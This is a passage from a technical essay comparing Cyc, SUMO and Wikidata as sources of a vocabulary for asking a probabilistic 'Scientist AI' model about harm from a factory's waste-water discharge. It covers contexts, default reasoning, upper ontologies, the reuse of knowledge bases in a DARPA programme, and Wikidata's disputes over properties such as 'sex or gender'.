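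Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories by 2010, some of them fifty levels down the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied the research version of Cyc that year, wrote that a trained ontologist could easily take several minutes to choose the right one. That is a large part of the eight to twelve minutes that an average assertion took.

Lenat and Marcus give a lower figure, about 10,000 named contexts in 2023. They say Cyc keeps the number down with functions that build a context from others when needed. The two figures may count different things, or Cycorp may have merged some contexts in between.

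When filing is this slow, people have a reason to put statements in the most general context. In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, a mailing-list discussion from 2026, the former Cycorp ontologist Doug Foxvog says that after he left, the company moved many statements about what kind of thing an individual is into `BaseKB`, the context from which all the others inherit. He calls this a major mistake, since Bilbo Baggins isn't a hobbit in all possible worlds. This is one former employee's view, and he doesn't say why Cycorp made the change, but convenience is a plausible motive.

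SUMO's editors wanted a single consistent theory. Niles and Pease, in *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, admit this might be unattainable and report a colleague's suggestion of a lattice with SUMO at the top and competing theories on separate branches below. Each path down the lattice would be internally consistent. The lattice would resemble Cyc's hierarchy but have far fewer contexts, each a deliberate choice between theories.

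Scientist AI's Predictor already takes a context, x, along with each statement. An asker can add "assume that the treatment plant was working" to x and see how the probability of harm changes. Because askers choose the assumptions when they ask, nobody has to sort a million assertions into contexts in advance. A vocabulary for such a system still needs a few named contexts that people will reuse, such as a country's legal limits for drinking water in a given year, but I would be surprised if it needed thousands.

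### Numbers or defaults

Cyc's team originally gave every assertion a numeric certainty factor. Lenat objected that nobody knows exactly how likely it is that you can see someone's nose but not their heart. People know only that the probability is high, so a figure like 0.99982 is made up.

Made-up figures also cause trouble when a program compares them. Suppose one person enters "birds can fly" at 0.95. Another, wanting to make penguins an exception, enters "penguins can't fly" at 0.96. A third, who isn't thinking about penguins, enters "cartoon animals can fly" at 0.955. A program that goes with the highest number will conclude that cartoon penguins can't fly, because of a 0.005 difference that nobody chose. Lenat found the scheme unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

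The Cyc team switched to default truth, where most assertions count as true unless something overrides them. People can add assertions such as "A is less likely than B" where the order matters. Cyc keeps numbers only where someone has real statistics.

To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies rules about which arguments to prefer. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, in their example, speak mainly Basque. Cyc gives priority to the argument based on Vitoria because it is more specific.

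When the steps of a long argument are only true by default, doubt builds up and the reader can't see how much. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37 per cent of the time, though the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong and suggest using a language model as a check.

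Most of Lenat's case against numbers doesn't apply to a model that learns its probabilities. One training process produces the figures by comparing them with data, so dozens of people aren't adjusting decimals to win arguments. The fact that any two numbers can be compared also becomes an advantage, because Scientist AI's safeguard depends on a numerical threshold, and a label like "harmful by default" can't be compared with one.

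Part of the objection still holds. Harm from the discharge is a latent variable, so there may be no outcomes to check the model's figure against, and the difference between 0.93 and 0.94 could be noise.

The problem can also return through the axioms. A program can test answers against "every poisoning is an illness" because that axiom has no exceptions. "People who live by the river drink from it" is only a default. If A usually implies B, but fails in a fraction ε of cases, the most a program can require is:

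$$P(B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(A)$$

Someone would have to supply ε, which amounts to a certainty factor. The designer should therefore mark each axiom as strict or default and use only the strict ones to test a model's answers. The axioms don't need to state how often people drink from rivers, because the model can learn that.

Numbers that describe the world belong inside a statement, as in "The discharge raised residents' risk of liver disease by two percentage points." The Predictor can estimate how likely that statement is to be true. The vocabulary shouldn't include predicates that express the Predictor's own degree of belief, such as `probablyHarmed`.

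### Building terms from other terms

A predicate forms a statement, while a function forms a name. `LiquidForm(nitrogen)` refers to liquid nitrogen, so it isn't true or false. Cyc has many such functions. `(ArmyFn NewZealand)` refers to the New Zealand Army, and a separate assertion guarantees that anything `ArmyFn` produces is an army, so nobody has to enter that fact for each country.

Functions save more symbols as the vocabulary grows. To refer to 200 chemicals and to the vapour, dissolved form and breakdown products of each, a language needs 800 symbols if everything has a separate name, but only 203 if it uses 200 names and three functions.

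Functions can also create categories. Matuszek and colleagues give this one, which covers all ambassadors to Turkey:

`(SubcollectionOfWithRelationToFn Ambassador basedInRegion Turkey)`

The same function gives the category of people who live downstream of the factory if we replace `Ambassador` with `Person` and use a suitable predicate for living downstream. Composed terms like this close many coverage gaps without the designer having to add a category for every group that someone might ask about.

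They also make it easy to write nonsense. Rules about argument types can reject `LiquidForm(Tuesday)` but might accept `LiquidForm(wood)`, since wood is a substance. Wood burns or decomposes before it melts, so that term refers to nothing. The same thing can also have two names. If the vocabulary has both `Water` and `LiquidForm(H2O)`, somebody has to state that they are equal, or a question about one will miss facts entered under the other.

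### Expressiveness against speed

CycL can express so much that reasoning in it is slow. A general theorem prover could in principle work on anything in CycL, but Lenat and Marcus describe it as hopelessly slow in practice. Cyc therefore stores assertions in several forms and passes each problem to its specialised reasoners, which number more than 1,100, up from 20 in 1989. One reasoner for relations like "located in" stores every indirect link in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step instead of following dozens of links.

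Cycorp kept the general prover as a last resort until it noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The company switched it off around 2013, by Lenat's account, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

SUMO's editors met the same problem when they used standard provers. SUO-KIF lets a whole formula be an argument, as in a belief or a purpose, but fast provers accept only first-order logic. In *First Order Reasoning on a Large Ontology*, Pease and Sutcliffe convert such formulas into lists of symbols that have no meaning for the prover. If SUMO contains "Mary believes that Mary likes Bill", the prover can still answer "Who does Mary believe likes Bill?" by matching the symbols. If it contains "Mary believes that Mary likes Bill and Sue likes Bill", the same query fails.

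Pease and Sutcliffe also ran 50 test queries on eight versions of the same content, which differed in details such as whether each rule stated the types of its arguments. The best versions answered 43 and the worst answered 15. The tests used a 2002 prover with a three-minute limit, so current software would presumably do better, but the gap between versions came entirely from how the statements were written.

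Someone questioning a trained model can avoid much of this trade-off. The Predictor estimates a probability without searching for a proof, so a complicated question needn't take longer to answer than a simple one. The trade-off returns when a program tests the answers against each other, because it must work out which statements imply which. A sensible compromise is to allow an expressive language for questions but keep the axioms used for testing simple, in forms like "every A is a B" and "no A is a B".

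### The factory question in three notations

The CycL version below treats the discharge and the harm as separate events. Names that begin with `X_` are invented for this example, and the rest are existing Cyc terms.

```
(thereExists ?DISCHARGE
 (thereExists ?HARM
  (thereExists ?PERSON
   (and
    (isa ?DISCHARGE X_WasteWaterDischarge)
    (performedBy ?DISCHARGE X_Company)
    (causes ?DISCHARGE ?HARM)
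    (victim ?HARM ?PERSON)
    (isa ?PERSON Person)
    (dateOfEvent ?HARM (YearFn 2025))
    (X_livesDownstreamOf ?PERSON X_Factory)))))
```

In English, the formula means that a discharge by the company caused an event in 2025 whose victim was a person living downstream. It doesn't name the victim, which suits the evidence. For example, a study might find that liver disease rose from two to three cases per thousand among 5,000 residents, which suggests about five extra cases without showing which residents had them.

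One victim is enough to satisfy the formula, so it loses the plural in "people", although Cyc can require a minimum number of victims. What counts as harm depends on how `victim` was defined. Because `causes` is all or nothing, the formula can't describe a discharge that merely worsened someone's asthma. Cyc also has a looser predicate, `causes-Underspecified`, but the asker would have to know about both to choose between them.

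My `X_livesDownstreamOf` repeats the mistake of the three-place `gives`, because it has no argument for the date and people move. In Cyc, the solution is to ask the question in a context that assumes the year 2025. The asker has to choose a context anyway, and the answer might be no in the company's own context.

The version in SUO-KIF has much the same structure:

```
(exists (?DISCHARGE ?HARM ?PERSON ?YEAR)
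  (and
    (instance ?DISCHARGE X_WasteWaterDischarge)
    (agent ?DISCHARGE X_Company)
    (causes ?DISCHARGE ?HARM)
    (instance ?HARM Damaging)
    (patient ?HARM ?PERSON)
    (instance ?PERSON Human)
    (instance ?YEAR (YearFn 2025))
    (during (WhenFn ?HARM) ?YEAR)
    (holdsDuring (WhenFn ?HARM)
      (X_livesDownstreamOf ?PERSON X_Factory))))
```

Here `patient` is the role of the person or thing the process affects. SUMO already has a class `Damaging`, for processes that stop the patient from working normally. It covers illness and broken machinery, but not a fisherman's lost income or an exposure that has no effect on the body.

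The `holdsDuring` line handles people moving house by requiring that the victim lived downstream while the harm was happening. SUMO's own rules also use `holdsDuring`. Allen (2020), in *Semantic Modeling with SUMO*, quotes one in which a device is on when the process of turning it off begins and off when it ends. But `holdsDuring` takes a formula as an argument, so converting the question for a fast prover turns its last two lines into meaningless symbols. The prover could then match a stored statement with the same wording, but couldn't use someone's address and a map of the river to work out that they live downstream.

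Wikidata uses a query language called SPARQL, in which numbers stand for properties:

```
ASK {
  ?person wdt:P31 wd:Q5 ;            # instance of: human
          wdt:P551 ?home ;           # residence
          p:P1050 ?illness .         # medical condition
  ?home wdt:P206 wd:X_River .        # next to body of water
  ?illness pq:P828 wd:X_Discharge ;  # qualifier: has cause
           pq:P580 ?start .          # qualifier: start time
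  FILTER(YEAR(?start) = 2025)
}
```

The query matches a person with a medical condition whose qualifiers give the discharge as its cause and 2025 as its start. This version loses the most meaning. It replaces harm with illness and "downstream" with "next to the river", so a village ten kilometres upstream also counts. The residence line ignores dates, though a longer query could check them through the residence statement's qualifiers.

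The query also needs an item for each victim, and Wikidata has few items for people who aren't publicly known. It returns "false" both when the discharge harmed nobody and when nobody has entered the harm, and for an ordinary factory the second is much more likely. An editor could instead create an item for the discharge and record how many people it injured, without naming them. A query could then check whether that number is above zero, but not where those people lived or when they fell ill.

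## Choosing the top-level categories

All three versions of the factory question rely on very general categories. In the SUMO version, the harm is a `Damaging`, which is a kind of process, and the victim is a `Human`, which is a kind of object. General categories like process and object make up the upper ontology, and the rest of the vocabulary falls under them. SUMO's builders argued about these categories at length. Lenat came to believe that most such arguments waste time, and the record mostly supports him, except where a general category affects who counts as harmed or responsible.

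### What a shared top is for

Suppose an investigator wants to combine three databases containing river measurements, clinic records and a register of companies. Translating each one directly into the others takes six translations. Translating each one into and out of a shared ontology also takes six. The shared ontology requires fewer translations only when there are more than three databases, because N databases need N(N − 1) direct translations but 2N through the ontology. For 10,000 systems, slides from GSAW (2024), a workshop on satellite ground systems, put the totals at about 100 million and 20,000, though some direct translations remain necessary.

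The databases must also classify the things they describe in the same way. A "case" might be a patient in the clinic's database and a lawsuit in the company register. In an upper ontology, a patient is an object and a lawsuit is a process. If the ontology includes an axiom that nothing is both, a program can detect when someone confuses the two kinds of case. Niles and Pease hoped for this kind of benefit from SUMO, though they promised only "some degree of interoperability" between systems that shared it.

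### How Niles and Pease merged SUMO

The Standard Upper Ontology project began as a mailing list in May 2000. In December the IEEE approved a working group for it, with James Schoening as chair. The group expected to need between 1,000 and 2,500 terms, with about ten defining statements for each.

Niles and Pease, then at the software company Teknowledge, wrote SUMO as a draft for the group. They first collected all the general-purpose ontologies they could find without licensing restrictions. These included upper levels by the computer scientist John Sowa and by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, as well as theories of time, of parts and boundaries, and of holes. Niles and Pease translated everything into one notation, SUO-KIF, but the sets of categories still overlapped. They then merged Sowa's upper level with Russell and Norvig's, which was easy because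 both were small and covered much the same ground. They used the result as the frame for everything else.

They compared the remaining concepts and axioms with this frame. When a useful concept had no counterpart in the frame, they added it, sometimes with new categories in between. They left out a few concepts that they thought too philosophical for engineers, such as Sowa's "Mediating Entity", which covers anything that brings two other things into a relation. A permit that ties a company to a regulator might be an example.

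Some concepts were the same idea in different terms. One theory of parts starts from "is part of" and another from "overlaps", but two things overlap exactly when they share a part:

$$\text{overlaps}(x,y) \leftrightarrow \exists z\,(\text{partOf}(z,x) \land \text{partOf}(z,y))$$

With definitions like this one, Niles and Pease could translate axioms from one theory into the other.

Concepts that partly overlapped were the hardest to merge. Sowa's "Class" and the "Set" of set theory are mostly alike, since both have members and subdivisions, but the members alone determine a set, while a class also has a condition for membership. If everyone living downstream fell ill in 2025 and nobody else did, "people living downstream" and "people who fell ill" would be one set but two classes. Niles and Pease kept both concepts. SUMO also has "Collection", for groups that exist in space and time and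 can gain or lose members, such as a football team. A village's population would be a collection, so SUMO separates the question of harm to the village from the question of harm to each villager.

SUMO's developers had particular trouble with the branch for processes because they found little earlier work that sorted processes into kinds. They adapted a classification of more than 3,000 English verbs and dropped the classes that didn't seem to describe real processes. Harm belongs to this branch, so a question about harm depends on one of the parts of SUMO with the least earlier work behind it.

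In July 2001 SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions. Its later growth took place mostly below the top. From June 2002 a large US government project paid for ontologies of subjects such as finance, government and geography. In 2003 the team began a middle layer, MILO, after linking SUMO to WordNet and finding that a vast number of word senses had no formal equivalent. They wrote a rough equivalent for every sense that occurred at least three times in a sample of labelled text, which took about a year. Pease and Benzmueller, in *Ontology Archaeology*, give the totals for 2010:

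| Part | Terms | Of which relations | Axioms | Of which if-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO proper | 1,173 | 353 | 4,741 | 932 |
| Middle layer (MILO) | 1,662 | 159 | 5,116 | 1,183 |
| Domain ontologies | 17,312 | 708 | 77,974 | 2,041 |
| Total | 20,147 | 1,220 | 87,831 | 4,156 |

SUMO proper came within the planned range of terms but had about four axioms per term, not ten. The domain ontologies have just over one if-then rule for every nine terms, so for most of their terms a user will learn the term's place in the hierarchy but little about what follows from it. There are also few relations for anyone who wants a question vocabulary. Cyc has 40,000 predicates, more than thirty times as many.

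### Whether a thing is wholly present at each moment

The mailing list's most heated debate was about how things exist in time. Suppose Ana was healthy in January and ill in September. Healthy and ill are incompatible, so how can one person be both?

One answer, which the group called 3D, is that Ana is wholly present at every moment of her life and has no "January part". She was healthy in January and ill in September, and the dates apply to her having each property. The 4D answer is that Ana has parts at different times, as a river has parts in different places. Her January part is healthy and her September part is ill. On this view, objects and processes are the same kind of thing, and a person differs from a flood only in being a slower and more stable process.

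Niles and Pease chose a 3D view for SUMO, so `Object` and `Process` are separate branches and nothing can belong to both. The choice was practical, because they wanted to include existing theories of processes and of parts, and the theories of parts assumed a real notion of an object.

Cyc mixes the two views. Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat-file* (1997) places the participants in an event in a category of existing things, but these things also have an extent in time. Lenat distinguished things like peanut butter, any portion of which is still peanut butter, from things like tables, since half a table isn't a table. Cyc applies the same distinction to time, so any stretch of scraping is still scraping, but half an academic year isn't an academic year. A discharge of waste water is like scraping, which is partly why discharges are hard to count.

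The Basic Formal Ontology, BFO, supports data sharing across all fields of science. *Foundational ontologies in action* (2022) compares it with six others, including DOLCE, on the same modelling cases. DOLCE aims to capture the categories behind natural language and common sense, according to Digital Twin Hub's *Top Level Ontologies*. BFO and DOLCE both keep objects apart from processes. EMMO, an ontology for materials science, takes the 4D view. In a simplified notation, "Ana lived in the village in March 2025" would look something like this:

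| Ontology | Objects and processes | The statement |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Separate | `holdsDuring(March2025, livesIn(Ana, Village))` |
| Cyc | Separate, but both extend in time | `livesIn(Ana, Village)`, in a context for March 2025 |
| BFO | Separate | `locatedIn(Ana, Village, March2025)` |
| DOLCE | Separate | `participatesIn(Ana, Residing1, March2025)` |
| EMMO | Both are 4D | `partOf(p, Ana)`, `during(p, March2025)`, `locatedIn(p, Village)` |

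If the data are complete, all five versions give the same answer to whether Ana lived there in March, but they can go wrong in different ways. The SUMO version puts one statement inside another, which fast theorem provers can't use properly. The EMMO version uses only ordinary two-place predicates, so a prover could combine it with a map of the river. But if parts of people count as people, a query for the number of people harmed has to count only whole people, or it might count Ana once for every part of her entered in the data.

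The disagreement causes more trouble when people merge data. A plume of solvent drifting down a river could be an object, because it has a size and a position, or a process, because it consists of solvent spreading. In a 4D ontology it can be both. Importing that data into SUMO unchanged produces a contradiction, because SUMO does not allow anything to be both an object and a process.

BFO's builders are also stricter about what exists. SUMO includes states, such as a device being off, but BFO's builders don't accept them as real entities, as Allen points out. "The treatment plant was off for a week" therefore needs a different description in BFO, perhaps in terms of the processes that failed to happen.

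### How the IEEE group ended

The working group never produced a standard. By 2001 it had two proposals, SUMO and a mathematical framework for relating ontologies. In 2004 its members voted to add another, by Philippe Martin. The motion passed by 40 votes to 4, out of 70 voting members, according to *Message 12552 of the SUO list*. That year Barry Smith, the philosopher most associated with BFO, wrote in a handbook chapter that people had largely abandoned the project of a single top-level ontology that was both non-trivial and widely adopted.

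People have kept writing new top-level ontologies. The Centre for Digital Built Britain's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies*, from 2020, has entries for 38. The international standards body ISO has since published standards for several of them, including BFO and DOLCE, so there are now several official ones to choose from. A robotics standard (IEEE, 2015) incorporated SUMO, but IEEE moved that standard to inactive status in March 2026.

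Schoening now chairs a different IEEE group, which works on the *Standard for Requirements for a Mid-Level Ontology and Extensions*, a project approved in 2022. The standard covers terms that several fields share and assumes that a top-level ontology already exists. The group's extensions include one for cyber security and one for facts about persons.

### Large trees and small trees

Lenat's team also spent time trying to get Cyc's top-level categories right, and he later regretted it. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, he saw the ontology of Electronic Dictionary Research, the Japanese project that had counted 200,000 words. At the top level, that ontology divided things into those with souls, including large trees, and those without, including small trees.

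Lenat, who told the story in 2022, thought this did little damage. Both kinds of tree need water and have roots, so the Japanese team had to enter each of those facts as two rules where Cyc needed one. He concluded that a poor choice of top-level categories only makes a knowledge base bigger.

This is right for rules that apply equally to both kinds of tree. A thousand such rules would need a thousand extra entries after the split, and a query about trees would have to mention both kinds. After those changes, the answers are the same as before. Someone could even add a `Tree` category that covers both kinds and enter each rule once.

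But someone has to write the second copy of each shared rule. If people forget one time in twenty, fifty copies will be missing for every thousand shared rules, and a query that needs one of them will omit the small trees without warning.

A worse problem is that everything below a category inherits its axioms. Suppose someone adds the reasonable-looking rule that killing a thing with a soul harms somebody. If the solvent kills a large willow on the riverbank, the program will now infer that the discharge harmed somebody, but it won't infer this if the solvent kills a sapling. Each later step is valid, and repeating rules doesn't fix the problem. A strange category is harmless as long as nobody attaches an important axiom to it.

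Suppose the top-level categories are things with souls and things without, and a tree gains a soul as it grows. If nothing can belong to both categories, and a tree belongs to its category for life, then an oak that was once a sapling leads to a contradiction. A 4D ontology could avoid this by putting the early part of the oak in one category and the later part in the other. In a 3D ontology, the top-level categories should be ones that a thing can't leave while it exists.

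The most damaging mistake is leaving out a distinction. Suppose a vocabulary has one category, `Discharge`, for both the act of releasing waste and the waste itself, and a rule that an event can only affect things present while it happens. If a release ends in March but solvent stays in the sediment and poisons someone in August, the program will rule out any connection between the release and the poisoning. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the vocabulary has no separate term for the solvent that remained.

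Cyc has made such distinctions carefully, but an asker who doesn't know about them can still get a wrong answer. Under `Action`, Cycorp refers readers to `performedBy` for intentional actions, while the more general `doneBy` also covers events such as a tornado destroying a building. The CycL version of the factory question uses `performedBy`. If the people entering data follow the distinction, that query will miss an accidental leak, and the answer "no" will wrongly suggest that the factory hasn't polluted the river.

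Responsibility also depends on what counts as an agent, a category that Cycorp's file describes as "very hard to define precisely". The file's test is partly whether a sentence sounds natural. We say that Microsoft bought a company, but it would be odd to say that corporate America or Microsoft's lawyers did. For the factory, the agent could be the company, the shift supervisor who opened a valve, or an automatic valve. If the data name the supervisor and the query names the company, the query returns nothing unless a rule also assigns an employee's responsibility to the employer.

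A designer can check for many of these problems before anyone enters data. For each top-level category, the designer can list the axioms that everything below it would inherit, then look for members that would violate them, such as a plume, a company or a contract. If a category has no axioms that matter to the questions people will ask, its exact boundary isn't worth debating.

### What a DARPA programme reused

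In the late 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High Performance Knowledge Bases programme. Two teams, led by the companies Teknowledge and SAIC, built systems to answer questions about an international crisis, such as "What risks may Iran expect in sponsoring terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia?" In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied how much existing knowledge the builders reused in the first year. They measured reuse as the share of the terms a task needed that came from an existing knowledge base, and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

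*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) covers two years of work by SRI, a research institute on the SAIC team. The researchers started from an upper ontology of about 3,000 terms, drawn largely from Cyc, and took only the part they needed. In the second year, they used a procedure to select that part. It began with a list of wanted terms, added the categories above each one and the categories its arguments had to belong to, and repeated this until nothing new turned up. The upper ontology had 16,434 axioms. The first selection had 446, and the last had 2,544.

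The tests made it hard to prepare answers in advance. In the first year, the organisers released a crisis scenario months ahead and sample questions weeks ahead. They then gave the teams 110 new questions and tested the systems immediately. The teams had four days to improve their systems before a retest, which added similar new questions to check whether the improvements were general. The organisers then changed the scenario and repeated the process.

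Chaudhri and colleagues report reuse rates of about 15 per cent from the upper ontology, 35 per cent from the knowledge base at the end of the first year, and 80 per cent from the knowledge base just before testing. The overall rates in their detailed results are 16, 21 and 62 per cent. Of the axioms the system used to answer questions, 8 per cent came from the upper ontology and 71 per cent from the pre-test knowledge base. So most of the reused material was recent work on the same subject, well below the top-level categories.

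The upper ontology supplied everything the team needed for time and for paths such as pipelines, and some of what they needed for space and actions. For the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" they had to add a category for ballistic missiles, but they could reuse the predicates for who performed an action, what device they used and which event came later. They also reused three of the five predicates in their model of risk: those for causing, for who benefits from an event and for who suffers from it. Someone writing the factory vocabulary could expect to borrow the same kinds of terms, but would still have to write the predicates for solvents, exposure and liver disease.

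These rates measure terms and axioms, not hours saved. A borrowed predicate can take longer to find and understand than a new one takes to write. Chaudhri and colleagues also noticed that engineers prefer their own representations to other people's. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability*, about a shared ontology for planning air campaigns, reports that an ontology well suited to one use is hard to make suitable for several, which may be a deeper limit on reuse.

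When the SAIC team merged its members' work at the end of the first year, it found that SRI and a Stanford group had represented support for a terrorist attack differently. One had a category of supporting actions, and the other had a predicate, `supports`, that linked an action to the attack. The two groups held a meeting and chose the predicate. Chaudhri and colleagues thought such conflicts would stop being a bottleneck once everyone built on the same well-designed core. That seems optimistic, because an upper ontology with a category for actions allows both representations.

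## Settling disputes over what a predicate means

The SRI and Stanford groups could settle their disagreement about `supports` in one meeting because they were on the same team and wanted the same system to work. A company and the people living downstream of its factory have opposite interests in what counts as harm, so they might never agree. Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata each have their own way of deciding what a predicate means.

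### Who decides

Cycorp's staff settle disagreements inside the company, and while Lenat was alive he often decided them himself. This is quick, and one person who remembers many past decisions can keep them consistent. Cycorp has published notes on some predicates, such as the difference between `performedBy` and `doneBy`, but outsiders can't read the arguments that led to them.

Microtheories also let Cyc avoid settling a dispute, since each side can keep its view in its own context. But somebody still chooses which views get a context. Provo reports this objection from Alison Adam, a critic of Cyc. She noted that Cyc had contexts for capitalism and Marxism but suspected that it might not have one for feminist economics, which counts women's unpaid work. The choice matters for the factory question because a vocabulary that counts only lost wages will record no loss for a woman who spends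 six months nursing her sick mother.

SUMO's technical editor, Pease, settles disputes over what a predicate means. Anyone can read the axioms and report a mistake to him, and anyone who dislikes his answer can change the axiom in their own copy. The same symbol then means different things in the two copies, which a shared ontology is supposed to prevent.

Wikidata's editors can store conflicting claims under one property, each with its own source, which works well when two books give different birth dates. Storing both claims doesn't help when editors disagree about what the property means, because they are then using one name for two relations. No one has final authority, so they have to debate the meaning in public.

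### How Wikidata creates and deletes a property

Wikidata's *Property proposal/Natural science* sets out the steps for proposing a property in the natural sciences. The proposer first checks that nobody has already created or proposed the property, then fills in a form with a description, the type of data, some examples and a reason for wanting it. Other editors comment and vote "support" or "oppose". Once there is consensus, the proposer marks the proposal as ready, and an administrator or a "property creator", an editor with special rights, can create the property. At least a week must pass between proposal and creation.

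In August 2024 an editor proposed a Wikidata property called "mode of reproduction", to record facts such as that bacteria reproduce by cell division. One editor thought it repetitive to record this for every species. Another opposed the proposal because the existing property *has characteristic* could do the job. The proposer answered that *has characteristic* already appeared in more than 200,000 statements of all kinds, which would make facts about reproduction hard to find. A supporter then pointed out that the proposal's examples wrongly implied that every plant reproduces both sexually and asexually. No one brought up awkward cases such as viruses until late November, and the proposal was still on the page in December. The discussion was mostly about whether Wikidata needed the property, with little about exactly what it would cover.

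To delete a Wikidata property, an editor lists it on a separate page with a reason, usually that it duplicates another property or confuses people. Discussion is supposed to last seven days, after which an editor who took no part in it closes it. If there is no consensus, the property stays. Editors may also keep a bad property because deleting it can break Wikipedia pages that use it. Deletion debates often repeat the debate over whether to create the property. In an example from Koutsiana and colleagues, an editor asked in 2020 to delete a property as redundant, and the person who had originally proposed the property replied that the community had already rejected that argument.

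Editors have had more trouble agreeing on how to change what an existing property means. In October 2019 one editor asked for a central, accepted process, and Wikidata still listed the request in April 2022.

*Navigating change* (Roszkowski, 2024) divides the creation of a new Wikidata property into initiation, knowledge work and closure. Ontology teams usually split the work between subject experts and engineers who know the logic, but Wikidata has no such division of labour and no expert jury. Roszkowski found that the process relies on community rules, which fix what a proposal must contain and who may close it. These rules make decisions orderly, but they don't give a toxicologist's opinion on `harms` more weight than anyone else's.

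### How often editors agree

Koutsiana and colleagues counted 481,088 discussion threads on Wikidata up to November 2021. They chose three of the channels where threads were longest and had the most participants, and read 23 threads from each. They classed 21 of these 69 threads as controversial.

| Channel | Threads in total | Average posts per thread | Controversial, out of 23 read |
|---|---|---|---|
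| Proposals for new properties | 10,009 | 8 | 2 (9%) |
| Requests to delete properties | 538 | 13 | 7 (30%) |
| Requests for comment, mostly on policy | 278 | 38 | 12 (52%) |

Koutsiana and colleagues found that Wikidata editors decide much faster about creating properties than about deleting them. Two or three votes are often enough to create one, and there were about 19 proposals for every deletion request. If new properties are easy to add and hard to remove, near-duplicates should pile up. The researchers suggest studying whether quick decisions hurt quality, but they didn't test it. *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (WikidataCon, 2025) criticizes ambiguous classes and inconsistent modelling across subjects, and says that editors have paid less attention to fixing such problems than to adding new classes. That fits the prediction about near-duplicates, though it is about classes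 more than properties.

Of the 21 controversial threads, 13 reached no consensus: ten were frozen, one was dismissed as irrelevant, and two were still open. The rate was lower among the other 48 threads, but 18 of them also reached no consensus, so controversy can't be the only cause. Koutsiana and colleagues found that some threads sat inactive for months before an administrator closed them, and that a quarter of the participants in controversial threads made one or two reasonable points and then left.

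These figures are rough. With only 23 threads per channel, the true share of controversial threads could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 per cent for proposals and from 13 to 53 per cent for deletions. Controversial threads lacked consensus more often than others (62 against 38 per cent), but a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Only one coder decided which threads were controversial, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

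The overall figure of 30 per cent is also easy to misread, because the study sampled equal numbers of threads from channels of very different sizes. Weighted by the number of threads in each channel, the estimate is about 11 per cent. A proposal for a new predicate is much less likely to become controversial than a policy question or a request to delete a predicate, but proposals are so numerous that, by the same estimate, they account for about three quarters of the controversial threads.

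### "Developer" and "programmer"

Two of Wikidata's properties for software are *developer* and *programmer*. In May 2018 an editor explained on the requests for comment page that *programmer* is a subproperty of *developer*, which amounts to an axiom:

`if programmer(s, x), then developer(s, x)`

In the same comment, the editor said to use *programmer* when you know who wrote the software, and *developer* when you know only the organisation. Another editor disagreed, arguing that programming is only one part of developing software, so someone can be a developer without being a programmer, and vice versa.

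If there are programmers who aren't developers, the axiom is false, and a program that relies on it will wrongly list some people as developers. The first editor's rule has a different problem. It makes the choice of predicate depend on what the person entering the data knows. Suppose a company's name is on a program and nobody knows who wrote it. Under this rule, *developer* is the right property, and *programmer* will become the right one if the author's name turns up, although the software hasn't changed. A question vocabulary can't work like this, because "we know only the organisation" isn't a fact about the software.

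Somebody then asked whether *developer* could also cover real estate. Another editor said no, because the instructions in the original proposal were to use *architect* or *structural engineer* instead. Editors were reading the old proposal as courts read the debates behind a law. Wikidata's procedure has an advantage over Cyc's here, because editors can still find the reasons for a definition years later, when they need to apply it to a new case.

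### "Sex or gender"

Wikidata created property P21 on 4 February 2013. According to a history by Cambridge University's Moore Library, its English label changed from "gender" to "sex" and back that same day. The label became "sex (or gender)" in December 2013 and "sex or gender" in January 2014, and it has kept that wording since.

The compromise ended the argument about the label but did not settle what the property means. According to a summary of a talk by the researcher Daniele Metilli on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' task tracker, it is unclear whether P21 refers to the sex assigned to someone at birth or to gender identity, and this confuses users. The English page has listed "biological sex", "gender identity" and "gender expression" as other names for the property. Its description, as reproduced in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023), also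 covers animals, which get the values "male organism" and "female organism". Editors have debated splitting the property since it was created.

Wikidata's editors changed the allowed values of P21, the "sex or gender" property. *How have you modelled my gender?* (Melis and Metilli, 2024) traces the move from a narrow binary to a model that includes trans and non-binary people. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) notes that editors have more recently given trans men and trans women their own values, separate from "male" and "female". In its sample of 6.5 million people, 80 per cent had a value for P21. Of those, 71.27 per cent were male, 28.71 per cent were female, and 0.02 per cent, or about a thousand people, had a trans or non-binary value.

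A query for people whose value is "female" therefore leaves out trans women recorded under the separate value, and the person who wrote the query may not know. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. A historian counting women in physics probably wants gender. A doctor checking whether a solvent causes miscarriages needs to know who could have been pregnant, which includes some trans men. No choice of values for a single property can serve both, because they are asking about different relations. Two properties would let each ask their own question, but editors would need evidence about both for every person, and most biographies give only one word.

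### Three definitions of harm

"Harm" has the same problem as "sex or gender", and philosophers have argued about its meaning for much longer. Below, u is a number for how well off a person is, and the action is the factory's discharge.

The simplest definition compares before and after. The discharge harmed Ana if she is worse off after it than she was before it:

$$u_{\text{after}} < u_{\text{before}}$$

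This fails if Ana was already ill and the discharge stopped her from recovering. She is no worse off than before, but most people would say the discharge harmed her.

A counterfactual definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

$$u_{\text{actual}} < u_{\text{without the discharge}}$$

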